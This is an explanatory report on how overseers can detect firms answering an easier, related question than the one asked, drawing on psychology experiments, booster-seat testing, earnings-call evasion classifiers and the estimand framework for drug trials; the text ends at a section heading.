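# How regulators detect answers to an easier question than the one they asked

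## What it means to answer an easier, related question

Regulators depend on the companies they oversee for much of what they know about safety. A drug regulator asks whether a medicine keeps patients alive, a bank supervisor asks how much a bank could lose in a crisis, and a government asks whether an AI system is safe to release. The company answers because it holds the data. Sometimes it answers an easier, related question instead, often with accurate data, and presents the result as if it had answered the harder one.

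In this report, an "overseer" is any regulator, supervisor, official review board or outside evaluator that examines a firm's answer. The asked question is what the overseer needs to know to make a decision. The answered question is the one that the firm's evidence, read literally, settles. The linking assumption is whatever must be true for the answer to that question to settle the asked question too. A substitution is the act of presenting an answer to an easier, related question as if it settled the asked question.

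Suppose a regulator asks the maker of a child's car seat whether the seat protects a child in a side impact. The maker replies, truthfully, that the seat never broke in ten side-impact tests. The maker has answered an easier question, whether the seat stays in one piece. To get from there to the regulator's question, the maker must also assume that a child in an unbroken seat avoids serious injury. The ten tests didn't check this, because nobody measured what happened to the dummy's head or neck.

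### Lies, refusals and open proxies

An overseer can expose a lie by checking it against the facts. Every statement in the car-seat reply passes that check. The error is in the maker's unstated inference that an intact seat means a safe child. The maker's engineers may sincerely believe this, so a substitution doesn't require any wish to mislead. A refusal to answer leaves a visible gap, and the overseer can press the firm or decide without the information. After a substitution, the overseer may not know that anything is missing.

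It is harder to distinguish a substitution from a proxy, which is a quantity that someone measures in place of the one that matters. Nobody can crash cars with children in them, so every crash test is a proxy. Drug trials have proxies called surrogate endpoints, such as a laboratory value measured in place of survival. A proxy is legitimate when its user states and supports the assumption that links it to the quantity that matters, so the same test result can be a legitimate proxy in one document and a substitution in another.

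The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), openly uses a proxy in its side-impact test for child seats. The test reproduces a 30-mph side collision on a sled that carries a vehicle seat and a door, according to NHTSA's announcement of the rule. The legal text, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Child Restraint Systems* (2022), gives reasons for the main features. About 60 percent of the children who died in side crashes while riding in child seats were in near-side impacts, so the agency simulated a near-side crash. Intrusion into the passenger space was an important cause of moderate to serious injury, so the door moves inward. Head injuries were more common (59 percent) than injuries to the torso (22 percent) or limbs (14 percent), and the pass criteria cover the head and, for the larger of two dummies, the chest.

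NHTSA also made the limits of its evidence clear. It calculated benefits for children up to age four and said only that it believed older children would benefit too. Any of these links could be weak, but a reader who doubts one knows which part of the analysis to check.

### Switching questions without noticing

The idea that people swap a hard question for an easy one comes from the psychology of judgment. Kahneman and Frederick (2012), in *Representativeness Revisited*, a chapter first published in 2002, called this attribute substitution. Kahneman (2018) restated the definition in a Nobel prize lecture: a person who has to assess one property of a thing (the target attribute) instead assesses a related property that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute). For example, someone estimating what share of long-distance relationships end within a year may base the estimate on how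 easily examples of quick breakups come to mind.

The lecture describes a strict test of the idea, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1973. They wrote a sketch of an imaginary graduate student, Tom W., who likes order, writes mechanically and has little sympathy for people. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated how many students each field had. The researchers had written the sketch so that Tom resembled students in the smaller fields, and the resemblance rankings and size estimates were negatively correlated (−0.65). A third group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in each, after being warned that the sketch was based on old tests of doubtful validity. Because the evidence was so poor, they should have gone by the size of the fields. Instead,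 their average ranking matched the resemblance ranking almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97), so they had answered a question about similarity when asked about probability.

In Kahneman's account, respondents who judge likelihood by similarity understand the question and "simply fail to notice that they are answering a different one". He accepts that people take "likely" to mean "similar" in some cases, such as a question about which basketball team will win, but finds it implausible that educated people have a concept of probability identical to similarity. When respondents notice the substitution, they adjust the answer or drop it. Time pressure makes this checking less effective.

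The easier question can also be one that is simply fresh in the mind. Strack, Martin and Schwarz asked students how happy they were with life and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but their correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first.

These experiments tested quick judgments by individuals. A company's reply to a regulator goes through drafts and reviews, which give its staff more chances to notice that it answers an easier question and sometimes more reasons to leave it that way. The experiments make it plausible that a company could substitute a question innocently, but they can't show how often its substitutions are innocent.

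### Switching questions on purpose

People also change the question knowingly, because they have something else to say. The marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker named this "response substitution". Kellogg Insight's *Answering Unasked Questions* (2012) describes the three experiments in which they tested it.

In one experiment, volunteers read about two hostesses. Anne spent $250 on a fondue set that she used once, and Jane spent the same amount taking friends to a fondue restaurant. Volunteers thought only Anne was wasteful. They rated her intelligence lower when that question came first than when they had already been able to criticize her wastefulness in an earlier question. In another experiment, people judged the quality of a snack bar from pictures, knowing whether its maker was a moral or an immoral company. Those with no space for comments used the quality rating to express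 their view of the company, and people who cared more about corporate morality did so more. In the last experiment, volunteers imagined excellent food and service at a restaurant, then rated only its décor and lighting. Those who thought this rating might convey their view of the whole restaurant gave higher scores when they did not know that they could comment later.

The effect extends to politics. Graham and Coppock (2021) discuss a poll of 575 Alabama voters about allegations against Roy Moore, a US Senate candidate. In the poll, 29 percent said the allegations made them more likely to support him. Graham and Coppock argue that such questions exaggerate how much news changes minds, partly because respondents use them to express something else.

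Gal and Rucker suggest an easy remedy, which is to tell people in advance that they will have room for other opinions. A company under examination also has other things it wants to say, such as about its investment in safety or its compliance record. Giving it a separate place to say them might keep them out of its answer to the examiner's question. But this is an analogy from consumers to firms, and firms have far more at stake.

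### Six forms of substitution

The invented car-seat maker can truthfully answer the wrong question in many ways. In each row below, the regulator has asked whether this seat protects a child in a side impact.

| Form | The maker's answer | Linking assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A different object | The previous model did well in a side-impact test. | The design changes since then make no difference in a side impact. |
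| A different measure | The seat did not break and the dummy stayed in it. | A child who stays in an unbroken seat escapes serious injury. |
| Different people or conditions | A dummy the size of a six-year-old did well at 15 mph. | Three-year-olds do as well, and so do children in faster crashes. |
| A shorter time span | Seats fresh from the factory did well. | Seats protect just as well after six years of sun and wear. |
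| More favourable assumptions | A computer model predicts low forces on the head if the belt is tight and the door holds. | Real belts are that tight and real doors hold, or the result barely changes when they do not. |
| A different kind of claim | Every design passes a safety review, and no parent has reported a serious injury. | The review catches seats that fail to protect, and serious injuries would have occurred by now and reached the maker. |

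The forms overlap, and a single answer can combine several. Different conditions and favourable assumptions are especially similar, but an overseer can change the assumptions by repeating a calculation with other inputs, whereas changing the conditions requires running another test.

Claims that a review exists or that no harm has been reported are the furthest from the question asked, because they may involve no measurement of protection at all. The existence of a review does not show that the review works. An absence of reported harm is some evidence of protection, but its strength depends on how many chances there were for harm to appear. Suppose a child seat leaves one child in ten seriously injured in a side impact. Ten such crashes would still pass without a serious injury about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). If parents fail to report some injuries, the lack of reports is even weaker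 evidence.

### Booster seats: a real case

American manufacturers gave answers much like these about booster seats, which raise a child so that the car's own belt fits. Evenflo, Graco and KidsEmbrace advertised boosters as "side-impact tested". The House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy's *Booster Seat Manufacturers Give Parents Dangerous Advice* (2020) draws on test protocols, results and videos that congressional staff obtained from seven manufacturers. The tests at Evenflo and Graco moved a bench sideways at about 20 mph and stopped it sharply, but nothing hit the bench. By comparison, one of the government's side-impact tests for whole cars drives a 3,015-pound barrier into the vehicle at 38.6 mph.

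Evenflo told a House subcommittee that it judged its side-impact tests by whether the seat held together and whether the dummy stayed in the seat and belt. Those criteria measure safety only if a seat that meets them also protects a child, and Evenflo's own videos contradict that assumption. ProPublica's *Evenflo, Maker of the Big Kid Booster Seat*, an investigation based on the videos and sworn testimony, describes dummies thrown far out of their shoulder belts in tests that Evenflo passed. The company's top booster engineer admitted under oath that a real child who moved that way could die or suffer catastrophic injuries. A technician with 13 years at Evenflo could not recall a booster ever failing a side-impact test, and a test that no seat fails cannot distinguish safe seats from dangerous ones. NHTSA told the subcommittee's staff in December 2020 that a standard that looks only at whether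 the occupant stays in place is not an adequate safety test (House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy, 2020).

KidsEmbrace changed which product its answer was about. It wrote on its website that its products had been through side-impact tests, but told the subcommittee that it had tested only a combination seat with the internal harness in use, and had never tested a belt-positioning booster. The website claim comes close to a plain falsehood, because its wording covered all the company's products.

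Evenflo disputes the criticism. Its general counsel, Amy Blankenship, told ProPublica that the Big Kid booster had always complied with federal rules, and that the company had records of hundreds of accidents in which children in the seat were unhurt or had only minor injuries. Both points can be true without answering whether the seat protects children in side-impact crashes. The federal rules contained no side-impact test, and a count of unhurt children means little without a count of the injured, on which ProPublica found no good federal data. David Sander, an Evenflo engineer, testified in a 2016 deposition that the company ran side-impact tests on its seats, but that he did not think it claimed the seats protected a child in such a crash. Parents reading the box had to assume for themselves that a seat tested this way would protect their child.

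### Why firms do it

Evenflo could write its own test because no official one existed. Congress told NHTSA in 2000 to start work on rules to reduce children's head injuries in side impacts. The agency proposed a test in 2014 and issued the final rule in 2022. NHTSA (2025) then proposed moving the compliance date from June 2025 to December 2026, and the trade magazine School Bus Fleet gave a shortage of sled time at test laboratories as one reason. The requirement now applies to new seats made after 5 December 2026 (ABC News, *Updated federal car seat safety requirements go into effect*, 2026). It covers only seats for children up to 40 pounds or about 43 inches tall, so a booster sold solely for bigger children still has no official side-impact test to pass.

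Data that answers the easier question often already exists, while answering the harder one requires a new test. For example, any crash video shows whether a dummy stayed in its seat, but measuring the forces on its head and chest takes instruments, a dummy suited to side impacts, and agreement on how much force is too much.

Commercial incentives also encourage firms to answer the easier question. Evenflo was competing with Graco, and it wrote in its business plan for the Big Kid that most mothers thought all seats were about equally safe and so chose on price and looks. When the company later added side wings to the seat, an internal document listed "increased perceived side protection" among the benefits. ProPublica found that the winged seat did no better than the old one in Evenflo's tests, though Blankenship maintained that the wings help in some side crashes. Deadlines add to the pressure,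 since a firm with four weeks to answer a regulator and no suitable study will tend to send the study it has.

### What an overseer can do with an answer

An overseer can read an answer, question it, demand the records behind it, run a test of its own, or penalise the firm. In the booster case, the words "side-impact tested" on the box did not reveal that the test lacked an impact. The subcommittee obtained Evenflo's two pass criteria and KidsEmbrace's admission within weeks by sending an information request, which is a formal written demand for answers and documents. The test records and videos then showed what a passing test looked like. NHTSA spent years building a test that measures something closer to injury.

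In a letter after the investigation, the House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy charged that none of the three companies had run a reasonable test that measured a child's risk of injury or death. Their tests had left that question out. The subcommittee could not impose penalties, so it urged the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, and state attorneys general to act.

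## Why a switched question goes unnoticed, and what makes readers notice

An overseer can challenge a substitution only after noticing it. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, measured how often listeners notice when a speaker answers a different question, which they call a dodge. In four experiments, people watched or heard part of a staged political debate. One speaker always gave the same answer about the cost of health care, which began "I am glad you asked me about this." The researchers changed only the question. Some listeners heard one about health care, others heard one about illegal drugs, and in one experiment another group heard one about the War on Terror. Afterwards, listeners picked the question's topic from a list of four. Rogers and Norton counted a correct choice as detecting the dodge.

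### One answer, three questions

The first experiment used a four-minute video and 333 people recruited online. Among those with no special instructions, 88 percent recalled the health care question, but only 39 percent recalled the drug question. Across all the groups that heard the drug question, 40 percent wrongly remembered it as being about health care. The answer's topic was clear in writing, since 94 percent of the 48 other people who read it on the page matched it to health care.

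Listeners spotted a switch more easily when the answer was further from the question's topic. Of 243 people who listened to a recording in a laboratory, 82 percent recalled the health care question, which the speaker's answer fitted, 70 percent the terrorism question and 54 percent the drug question. They also rated how honest, capable, likeable and trustworthy he was, on a scale from 1 to 6. He averaged 3.46 with the health care question, 3.28 with the drug question and 2.75 with the terrorism question. The difference between the first two scores was small enough to be chance.

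Delivery affected these ratings more than relevance did. In an experiment with 275 people, the speaker sometimes answered the health care question in the same words but with added pauses and "um"s. Listeners rated him 2.78 for this halting but relevant answer and 3.24 for a fluent answer to the wrong question.

The last experiment (288 people) tested whether it helps to keep the text of the question on the screen during the answer, as some broadcasters do. Recall of the drug question rose from 39 to 88 percent. The table gives the results for everyone who heard that question.

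| Listeners who heard the drug question | Share who recalled it |
|---|---|
| Told to notice whether they liked the speakers | 25% |
| No special instructions, first experiment | 39% |
| No text on screen, last experiment | 39% |
| Audio recording in a laboratory | 54% |
| Video in the fluency experiment | 67% |
| Told to check whether the speakers answered | 69% |
| Question on screen throughout | 88% |

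Without help, recall ranged from 39 to 67 percent, so these experiments don't give a reliable figure for how often people miss a switch. Guessing alone would produce 25 percent. The comparisons within each experiment are more reliable, because the researchers assigned listeners to groups at random.

Remembering the question is also only a proxy for noticing the switch, because a listener who saw the words on the screen could remember them without comparing them with the answer. In the laboratory experiment, people who remembered the terrorism question rated the speaker much lower than those who forgot it (a correlation of −0.49), but remembering the drug question made almost no difference to the rating (0.08). Some of the people who remembered the drug question probably either missed the mismatch or didn't mind it.

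### Judging the speaker instead of the answer

Rogers and Norton base their explanation on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate, which includes giving relevant replies. Listeners therefore don't routinely check for relevance. Their attention is limited, and by default they use it to decide whether they like and trust the speaker. They don't notice a switched question if the answer's topic is close to the one asked about, but a remote topic is jarring enough to make them check.

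The first experiment tested this by varying the instructions. People told to think about whether they liked the speakers did about as badly (25 percent) as people told nothing (39 percent), and the difference was not statistically significant. People told to check whether the speakers answered did much better, at 69 percent. Rogers and Norton infer that the uninstructed listeners were already busy judging the speaker, though they say this needs further research. They also suggest that the answer may alter the listener's memory of the question, which would explain why many people "remembered" a health care question. On either explanation, having the question in view should help.

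### From listeners to regulators

Unlike these listeners, regulators have the question in writing, time to read the answer and knowledge of the subject. The results from the 48 people who read the speaker's answer suggest that reading helps, but they had only one paragraph and were asked specifically to match it to a question. In a 300-page submission, the answer may be far from any statement of the question, and a reader who relies on memory at that point is in much the same position as the listeners.

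People also miss switches in print. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) gave 98 students 40 written trivia questions, half of which contained a wrong name or term like this. They warned the students that some questions had no answer and offered "can't say" as an option for every question. The students still fell for about half of the altered questions (9.7 out of 20). Ignorance explains part of this, since students in a separate test knew only about 70 percent of the underlying facts. But paying students for correct answers in later experiments reduced the errors only slightly.

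A switch is also harder to notice when the replacement resembles the original. In the original research on the illusion, which Speckmann and Unkelbach review, people missed the switch when Noah was replaced with a biblical name similar in meaning, but the illusion disappeared when the replacement was Nixon. A regulator might similarly miss that a test report covers last year's model if its name differs from the current one by a single digit.

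Expertise offers some protection. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, studied whether people overlook such errors in their own field. Speckmann and Unkelbach summarize the result as a weaker illusion among experts. Research on auditors suggests that experts may also need a reminder to look. Peecher, one of the researchers, told the University of Illinois News Bureau that a prompt helped experienced auditors detect fraud, but audit students given the same prompt did no better than chance. His colleague Hobson thought that veteran auditors subconsciously avoid false accusations and so need some encouragement. Detecting fraud is different from noticing a switched question, but an examiner who has to work with a firm for years has a similar reason to hold back.

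In the experiment closest to a regulator's work, *Overcoming Deceptive Evasions in Earnings Calls* (Barcellos, 2025) found that investors did not notice answers to a different question, but that suspicious investors were better at telling them from proper answers. Suspicion here means suspending judgment, looking for evidence on both sides and considering rival explanations. It did not lead investors to mark down adequate answers, as general distrust of the firm might well have done.

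None of these experiments tested regulators reading a firm's submission, but they make it doubtful that time, motivation and knowledge are enough for readers to notice a switched question unless they deliberately compare the answer with the question.

### Non-answers in earnings calls

Company managers hold regular conference calls on their results and take questions from financial analysts. These calls give researchers millions of questions and answers to study. Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2019), in *Non-answers during conference calls*, wrote a program that searches managers' replies for phrases such as "we do not disclose those numbers" or "I don't know". They had people label 1,796 randomly chosen replies, developed the search patterns on 1,296 of these, and tested them on the other 500.

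The program classified 89.2 percent of the 500 test replies correctly, only slightly better than the 86 percent it would have got by never flagging anything. The published rates imply that 71 of the replies were non-answers. The program found 56 of them and wrongly flagged 39 other replies.

The program flagged roughly 11 percent of replies in about two million exchanges from 2002 to 2015, and the rate stayed stable over the period. By industry, it ranged from 9 percent in materials and energy to 13 percent in telecommunications and health care. Most flagged replies were refusals. Claims of being unable to answer were less common, and offers to talk after the call were rare.

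Managers avoided more questions when competition was stronger. Within the same call, they were also about 6.5 percentage points more likely to leave a question unanswered if it named a product or organization, and competition widened this gap. Gow and colleagues tested whether competition was the cause by using the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries to isolate competitive pressure that the American firms had not created themselves, and they found the same pattern.

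Firms became more forthcoming when they needed money. Non-answers fell before firms issued shares or debt, and among financially distressed firms after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. But managers were less likely to answer questions about future performance shortly before raising money, when the risk of a lawsuit was higher.

These findings suggest that a manager may withhold an answer to keep it from competitors or plaintiffs, as well as to hide bad news. Managers have fewer of these reasons to withhold information from an overseer who can keep it confidential. Investors, however, treat silence as a bad sign. Wöbbeking's *Analysis of earnings calls*, which covers 1.2 million answers, reports that a company's share price falls shortly after its managers dodge questions or give muddled answers.

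The search patterns catch open non-answers but miss substitutions. Gow and colleagues give the example of Shantanu Narayen, the chief executive of Adobe. When asked why Adobe's traditional software cost more in Australia, he kept talking about the importance of Creative Cloud, another Adobe product. His reply contained no phrase for the program to find. The 11 percent figure therefore leaves out most replies of this kind and can't show how common they are.

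### Detecting evasion by machine

Newer systems use language models, which can compare the meaning of a reply with that of the question. *EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026) classifies replies from earnings calls as direct, intermediate or fully evasive. The intermediate class includes replies that address an adjacent topic, so many substitutions belong there. The researchers trained a small model, Eva-4B, on 84,000 exchanges labelled by larger AI models, then tested it on 1,000 exchanges labelled by humans.

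They report F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a system's labels that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. Eva-4B averaged 84.9 across the three classes, compared with 84.6 for Gemini 3 Flash, 84.4 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 80.9 for GPT-5.2. Eva-4B scored 92.4 on fully evasive replies but only 80.1 on intermediate ones. People also find intermediate replies difficult to label. When two people labelled the same 100 exchanges, they disagreed on 11, and 10 of those disagreements involved the intermediate class.

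Ma and colleagues read Eva-4B's 152 errors. About half were false alarms, in which the model labelled a direct answer as intermediate, typically because the manager had hedged. For example, an analyst asked whether something was still expected to happen, and the manager said "We do expect it to occur soon." Human labellers accepted this as direct. A regulator who relied on such a tool might penalise firms for honest uncertainty.

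Another error matters more for catching substitutions. When analysts asked for a number and got a list of specific actions instead, the model tended to label the reply direct because it was so specific, while people labelled it intermediate because the number was missing.

Political interviews present the same difficulty. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) was a competition for systems that classify American presidents' answers. The best system scored 0.89 out of 1 at sorting answers into clear replies, ambivalent replies and clear non-replies. With nine finer labels, the best score was 0.68 and the median about 0.52. Systems had particular trouble telling apart dodging, deflection, overly general answers and implied answers.

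The errors cluster around replies that partly answer the question. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tzouvaras, Skianis and Voulodimos, 2026) examines the 53 errors that its system, which came third on the three-way task, made on 308 answers. In 46 of them, the system confused clear and ambivalent replies, and it never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply. It was wrong on 11 percent of the answers that human labellers agreed on and 33 percent of those they disagreed on.

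Other researchers also analyze the speaker's voice. In *Lie to me*, Chen and Zhang (2026) use the audio and text of earnings calls to predict mainly whether a company will file its reports late. They treat this as detecting evasiveness, which requires its own assumption that late filing is linked to evasive answers. But a company can file late for reasons unrelated to how its managers answered questions.

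These scores come from particular models, and newer ones may do better. A larger limit for overseers is that the scores measure whether a reply sounds responsive. The car-seat maker's reply that its seat never broke in ten side-impact tests is specific, confident and on topic, so such a system could easily label it direct. To find the gap, the system would have to consider what the side-impact tests measured. Ma and colleagues caution against using their model's output as sole evidence for regulatory action, and Thomas and colleagues give a similar warning about politicians. A sensible use of these systems would be to pick out passages for a person to read closely.

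### Reading the question and answer side by side

The experiments suggest a simple way to do that close reading. The reader copies out the question that was asked and keeps it in view, writes down the question the answer settles, lists the differences between the two, and names the linking assumption behind each difference. It helps to write the second question from the answer alone, as the 48 readers in effect did, so that the first doesn't influence the reading.

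Suppose a regulator asks the maker of a carbon monoxide alarm: "Will this alarm wake people who are asleep at home before the gas harms them, throughout its seven-year life?" The maker replies:

> We exposed 200 alarms from our production line to carbon monoxide at 300 parts per million. All of them sounded within three minutes, at 85 decibels measured from three metres away. Customers have reported no failures since we launched the alarm two years ago.

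Read literally, this answers two narrower questions: whether new alarms sound quickly and loudly at one high concentration of gas, and whether any customer has reported a failure in the first two years. The following list compares these with the regulator's question.

| Asked | Answered | Linking assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Do people wake up? | The horn reaches 85 decibels at three metres. | That is loud enough to wake a child, or an adult behind a closed door. |
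| Does this happen before the gas harms them? | The alarm sounds within three minutes at 300 parts per million. | It also sounds in time at lower concentrations, which do harm over hours. |
| Does it work for seven years? | New alarms worked. | The sensor stays sensitive as it ages. |
| Does it work in homes? | Customers have reported no failures. | Owners would notice a dead sensor and report it. |

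Listing the assumptions makes the weak points easier to see. For instance, an alarm with a dead sensor looks the same as a working one until there is a leak, so a lack of complaints is very weak evidence that the alarms work. The reader can then ask which assumption would change the decision if it were false. The ageing of the sensor is a strong candidate, because every alarm will age and the maker has offered no evidence about it.

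A difference on the list doesn't prove that the answer is inadequate. If the maker had also collected 60 alarms after seven years in people's homes, and all of them had passed the same test, that would have supported the assumption about ageing. The regulator could then have accepted the tests on new alarms as a legitimate proxy where ageing was concerned and concentrated on the other differences. Writing down the assumption gives the maker a fair chance to defend it.

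Nobody has tested this exact procedure on regulators, and it would take too long to apply to every paragraph of a large submission, so it makes most sense for the few answers on which a decision depends. The procedure also needs a specific question to copy. Rogers and Norton warn that the captions broadcasters put on screen, such as "the economy", are often so vague that they may help a speaker dodge. If the regulator had asked only "Is the alarm safe?", it would have had much more trouble saying which parts of the question the maker had left unanswered.

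## Stating the question precisely before the answer arrives

Drug trials have the most developed method for making a question precise in advance. In a randomized trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a new drug or to a comparison such as a placebo, then compare the groups' outcomes. They write a detailed plan, the protocol, before they start. But *A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* (Mitroiu, Oude Rengerink and colleagues, 2020) found that companies usually stated a trial's aim only as studying a drug's effect, compared with a control, in patients with a certain disease.

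That wording doesn't cover patients who stop taking the drug because of side effects, need a second medicine, or die. Researchers can count these patients as they are, leave them out, or estimate what would have happened otherwise, and each choice answers a different question.

Drug regulators and companies agree on common standards through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which completed a guideline on this problem, E9(R1), in November 2019. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). The guideline centers on the estimand, an exact description of the treatment effect that a trial is meant to estimate. The estimand is the question, and researchers choose it before the statistical method used to answer it. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) traces the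 idea to a 2010 report on missing trial data by the US National Research Council. The FDA's version is formally a recommendation, but *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) reports that regulators in Europe, the US, Canada and China now require estimands in applications.

### The five parts of the question

Suppose a company is testing a daily pill for knee pain. Its estimand would need five parts:

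- Treatment: the pill, compared with a placebo, every day for 12 weeks.
- Population: adults with moderate knee pain.
- Variable: how much each patient's pain score improves between the start and week 12.
- Handling of intercurrent events: how to count patients who stop taking the pill early.
- Summary measure: the difference in average improvement between the two groups.

An intercurrent event happens after treatment starts and either changes what a patient's measurement means or makes the measurement impossible. If a patient stops taking a pain pill, their pain score at week 12 means something different about the pill, and if the patient dies, there is no score. A missed appointment is not an intercurrent event, because the patient's pain could still have been scored that day. It leaves a gap in the data but doesn't change the researchers' question.

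### One trial, five answers

Suppose 100 patients receive the pill. Seventy stay on it and improve by an average of 1.0 point. The other 30 stop early and have improved by only 0.1 at week 12. All the placebo patients keep taking the placebo and improve by 0.2. E9(R1) offers five strategies for handling the 30 who stopped, and each gives a different figure for the pill's effect.

| Strategy | Question it answers | Effect in the example |
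|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How much does it help to be prescribed the pill, whether or not patients keep taking it? | 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.53 |
| Hypothetical | How much would the pill help if everyone stayed on it? | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.80 |
| Composite | How much does the pill help if stopping counts as no improvement? | 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.2 = 0.50 |
| While on treatment | How much does the pill help for as long as patients take it? | 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.68 |
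| Principal stratum | How much does the pill help the kind of patient who can stay on it? | 1.0 − 0.26 = 0.74 |

The treatment policy figure, 0.53, helps a doctor decide whether to prescribe the pill, because some of the doctor's own patients will also stop taking it. To calculate the figure, researchers have to keep measuring patients who have stopped.

The hypothetical figure, 0.80, depends on how the 30 patients would have done if they had stayed on the pill, which nobody observed. The calculation assumes that they would have improved by 1.0, like the rest. If they would have improved by only 0.4, the effect falls to 0.62. Both 0.53 and 0.80 can be correct, but if a regulator asks about the effect of prescribing the pill and a company gives 0.80, the company has answered an easier question.

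Anyone asking a hypothetical question also needs to say how the patients would have stayed on treatment. Kahan and colleagues discuss an asthma drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients might continue by taking a painkiller or a lower dose, and the results could differ. The FDA sees little value in asking what would have happened if patients had carried on despite a bad reaction, since not tolerating a drug may itself be a poor outcome. Other hypothetical questions are more useful, such as what would have happened if patients had not taken extra medicine. In a diabetes trial that Drury and colleagues describe, more patients on placebo than on semaglutide needed extra medicine to control their blood sugar. That medicine would tend to narrow the gap between the groups, so a treatment policy comparison could hide some of the effect of semaglutide itself.

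The composite strategy makes the event part of the result. Drury and colleagues give the example of a trial of a drug for nasal polyps in which some patients needed surgery. Surgery is likely to improve their nasal scores, but needing it means the drug failed. Counting only the scores could make these failures look like successes, so researchers can give patients who need surgery a poor score instead.

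The while-on-treatment figure uses each patient's last measurement before stopping. The table assumes that the 30 patients had improved by 0.6 by then. This strategy suits a drug that relieves symptoms in dying patients, because the aim is comfort before death. It can mislead if a disease worsens over time and one group stops earlier, because that group's scores come from a healthier stage.

A principal stratum is a group of patients defined by how they would respond to a treatment, such as those who could stay on the pill. Placebo patients don't take the pill, so researchers can't tell which of them could have stayed on it. They have to estimate how those patients did, and the table uses an assumed improvement of 0.26. Comparing the 70 patients who stayed on the pill with all the placebo patients would be simpler, but the 70 might be healthier than the placebo group.

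Kahan and colleagues point out that the treatment policy, composite and while-on-treatment strategies need few assumptions in a randomized trial with no missing data. The hypothetical and principal stratum strategies need assumptions that the trial's data cannot test.

### Two figures for the same drug

Real trials produce the same kind of split. In *Lilly's triple agonist, retatrutide, delivered powerful weight loss in pivotal Phase 3* (2026), Eli Lilly announced that people on the highest dose of its obesity drug lost an average of 28.3 percent of their weight over 80 weeks, compared with 2.2 percent on placebo. These figures answer the hypothetical question of what would have happened if everyone had stayed on their assigned treatment and used no prohibited weight-loss treatments. For the treatment policy question, which includes people whether or not they did so, the losses were 25.0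 and 3.9 percent. The difference between drug and placebo was therefore 26.1 percentage points for the first question and 21.1 for the second.

Lilly put the larger figure at the top, but it also published the smaller one and defined both questions in its endnotes. A careful reader can choose the figure that fits their question. The FDA's draft guidance on obesity drugs, *Obesity and Overweight* (2025), generally recommends including a treatment policy analysis, according to RAPS's *FDA proposes update to 18-year guidance*.

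The choice can affect smaller benefits even more. *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are* (Cro, Kahan and colleagues, 2022) cites a trial that compared weekly with daily insulin. Weekly insulin would have lowered a measure of long-term blood sugar by an estimated 0.18 percentage points more than daily insulin if everyone had followed the treatment and taken nothing else. Regardless of what patients took, the difference was 0.09 points. Neither difference was statistically significant.

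### How often trials leave the question unclear

Cro and colleagues reviewed 255 randomized trials that six leading medical journals published in 2020. None fully stated its main question, and statisticians could work it out from the described methods in only 117 trials (46 percent). The main obstacle was intercurrent events, which occurred in 242 trials (95 percent). The reviewers could tell how researchers had handled these events in only 125 trials (49 percent), 96 of which used the treatment policy strategy throughout. Among 24 trials in which some patients died, 19 estimated the effect as if nobody had died.

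Even when experts could reconstruct the question, an ordinary reader might have guessed wrong. One trial of the drug baricitinib for eczema included every randomized patient in the analysis, which suggests a treatment policy question. But the researchers discarded measurements taken after patients stopped the drug or needed extra treatment. They then used a statistical model to estimate what those measurements would have been if the patients had stayed on the drug without extra treatment, so the trial answered a hypothetical question.

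Cro and colleagues also found 112 trials that handled intercurrent events differently in an additional analysis. In 63 of these, the researchers wrongly presented that analysis as a check on the main result. A real check, called a sensitivity analysis, keeps the question the same and changes an assumption. In the knee-pain example, replacing 1.0 with 0.4 for the patients who stopped would test the hypothetical figure of 0.80, but calculating the treatment policy figure of 0.53 would not, because it answers a different question.

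Many of the 255 trials began before ICH completed its guideline, so their researchers could hardly have followed it. Protocols might also be clearer than published articles. But *Estimands in published protocols of randomised trials* (Kahan, Morris and colleagues, 2021) examined 50 protocols published in October 2020 and found that none stated the estimand for its main outcome, and 74 percent contained too little information to work it out.

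For the largest review, *Are estimands being correctly used?* (2025), Clark, Wicentowski and colleagues searched for the word "estimand" in 29,212 UK applications for ethical approval of trials from 2011 to 2020. They found it in 122, of which 81 tried to define at least one part of the main estimand. These made up 0.1 percent of applications before the draft guideline, 0.6 percent during the consultation and 2.1 percent in the year after ICH adopted the final version. The share that defined the estimand correctly hardly changed.

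| Part of the estimand | Protocols that defined it correctly (out of 81) |
|---|---|
| Variable | 59 (73%) |
| Summary measure | 44 (54%) |
| Treatment | 36 (44%) |
| Population | 29 (36%) |

Most of the failures were omissions, but 35 protocols described the population as the patients whose data the researchers would analyze, instead of the patients they wanted to learn about. This makes a later substitution harder to see. If a company defines its population as the patients with usable data, its results will always seem to match its question, even if the patients who had trouble with the drug are missing.

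The review stops in December 2020, so it can't show whether practice has improved since. It would also have missed any application that stated its question precisely without using the word "estimand".

### How missing data can change the question

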